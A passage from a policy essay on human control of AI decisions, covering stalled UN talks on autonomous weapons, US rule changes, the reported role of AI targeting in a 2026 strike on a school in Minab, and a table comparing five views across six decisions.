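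States also interpret the remaining words differently. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, Turkey's delegate said that references to human control and judgment should not imply constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

The treaty's members met again in November but could not agree to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the 128 member states decide by consensus, so opposition from powers including the United States and Russia was enough to block negotiations. On 21 November they instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, leaving open until the drafting ends whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of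 the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

American rules may change sooner. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in the same month a Senate committee endorsed a draft law that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment". The law would make this standard harder for a future administration to drop, but no more precise.

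### The strike on Minab

At the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026, a strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials attribute the deaths at the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

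Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike. The public record therefore does not establish that software selected the school, or how long anyone spent considering it.

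The number of targets also doesn't show whether humans really decided. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a single officer had approved them all, the approvals could hardly have meant much. If 50 teams had shared them equally, each team would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have studied many of the targets before the war. To find out, investigators would need to know who approved the strike, what information they saw, how old it was and how often they rejected a target.

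If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, more time with the same file might not have saved the children. An officer with only an old record of a building has nothing independent to check it against, like the officials who checked the face match for Robert Williams. A recent photograph, or someone assigned to check the building's current use, would have helped more than another approval. The law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, whether or not they use AI.

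A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not cover such a strike if a human approved the target, because the weapon would not have selected and attacked it without human intervention. Directive 3000.09 also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and CSIS warns that people still think of autonomous weapons as drones and munitions rather than the software that directs them. CSIS would extend the definition to that software, but only if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would still exclude a system that recommends 1,000 targets to officers who approve them too quickly. Rules for such systems would have to specify how recent the evidence must be and how much of it a human must examine.

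### What each view would require

The table applies the five views to six decisions, including some that the views' supporters have not discussed. For lethal force, the risk-based column follows the Red Cross's proposals, because the EU's AI Act does not cover military uses.

| Decision | Only a human may decide | Fundamental rights first | Control rises with risk | The more accurate decides | Critics of human review |
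|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | An officer decides each time | Reasonable suspicion, reasons and a prompt hearing | An officer decides, with extra checks on a face match | Whoever causes fewer wrongful arrests | No police facial recognition |
| Detention before trial | A judge considers every case | A lawful ground, proportionality and a prompt hearing before a judge | A judge decides and may use a regulated score | The score, if it beats judges at the same detention rate | A judge without a score, unless trials show that it helps |
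| Surgery | A surgeon decides, with the patient's consent | Informed consent and a remedy for harm | A surgeon can stop a tested robot | Whoever gets better results, with consent | Proof that surgeon and robot work well together |
| Prescription | A clinician approves each one | Consent, with disclosure that software decided | Approval for dangerous drugs, samples for mild ones | Software, where it makes fewer serious errors | Software alone if it has proved reliable, not a token signature |
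| Emergency device | Humans set its limits; a literal rule would forbid it | Safe design and prior or presumed consent | Safety testing, but no approval of each action | The device, if it saves more people | The device, since approval would only add delay |
| Lethal force in war | A human selects each target | Compliance with the law of war and an investigation of unlawful deaths | No autonomous targeting of people, and strict limits on other targets | Whoever kills fewer people unlawfully | No use until tests show that human control works |
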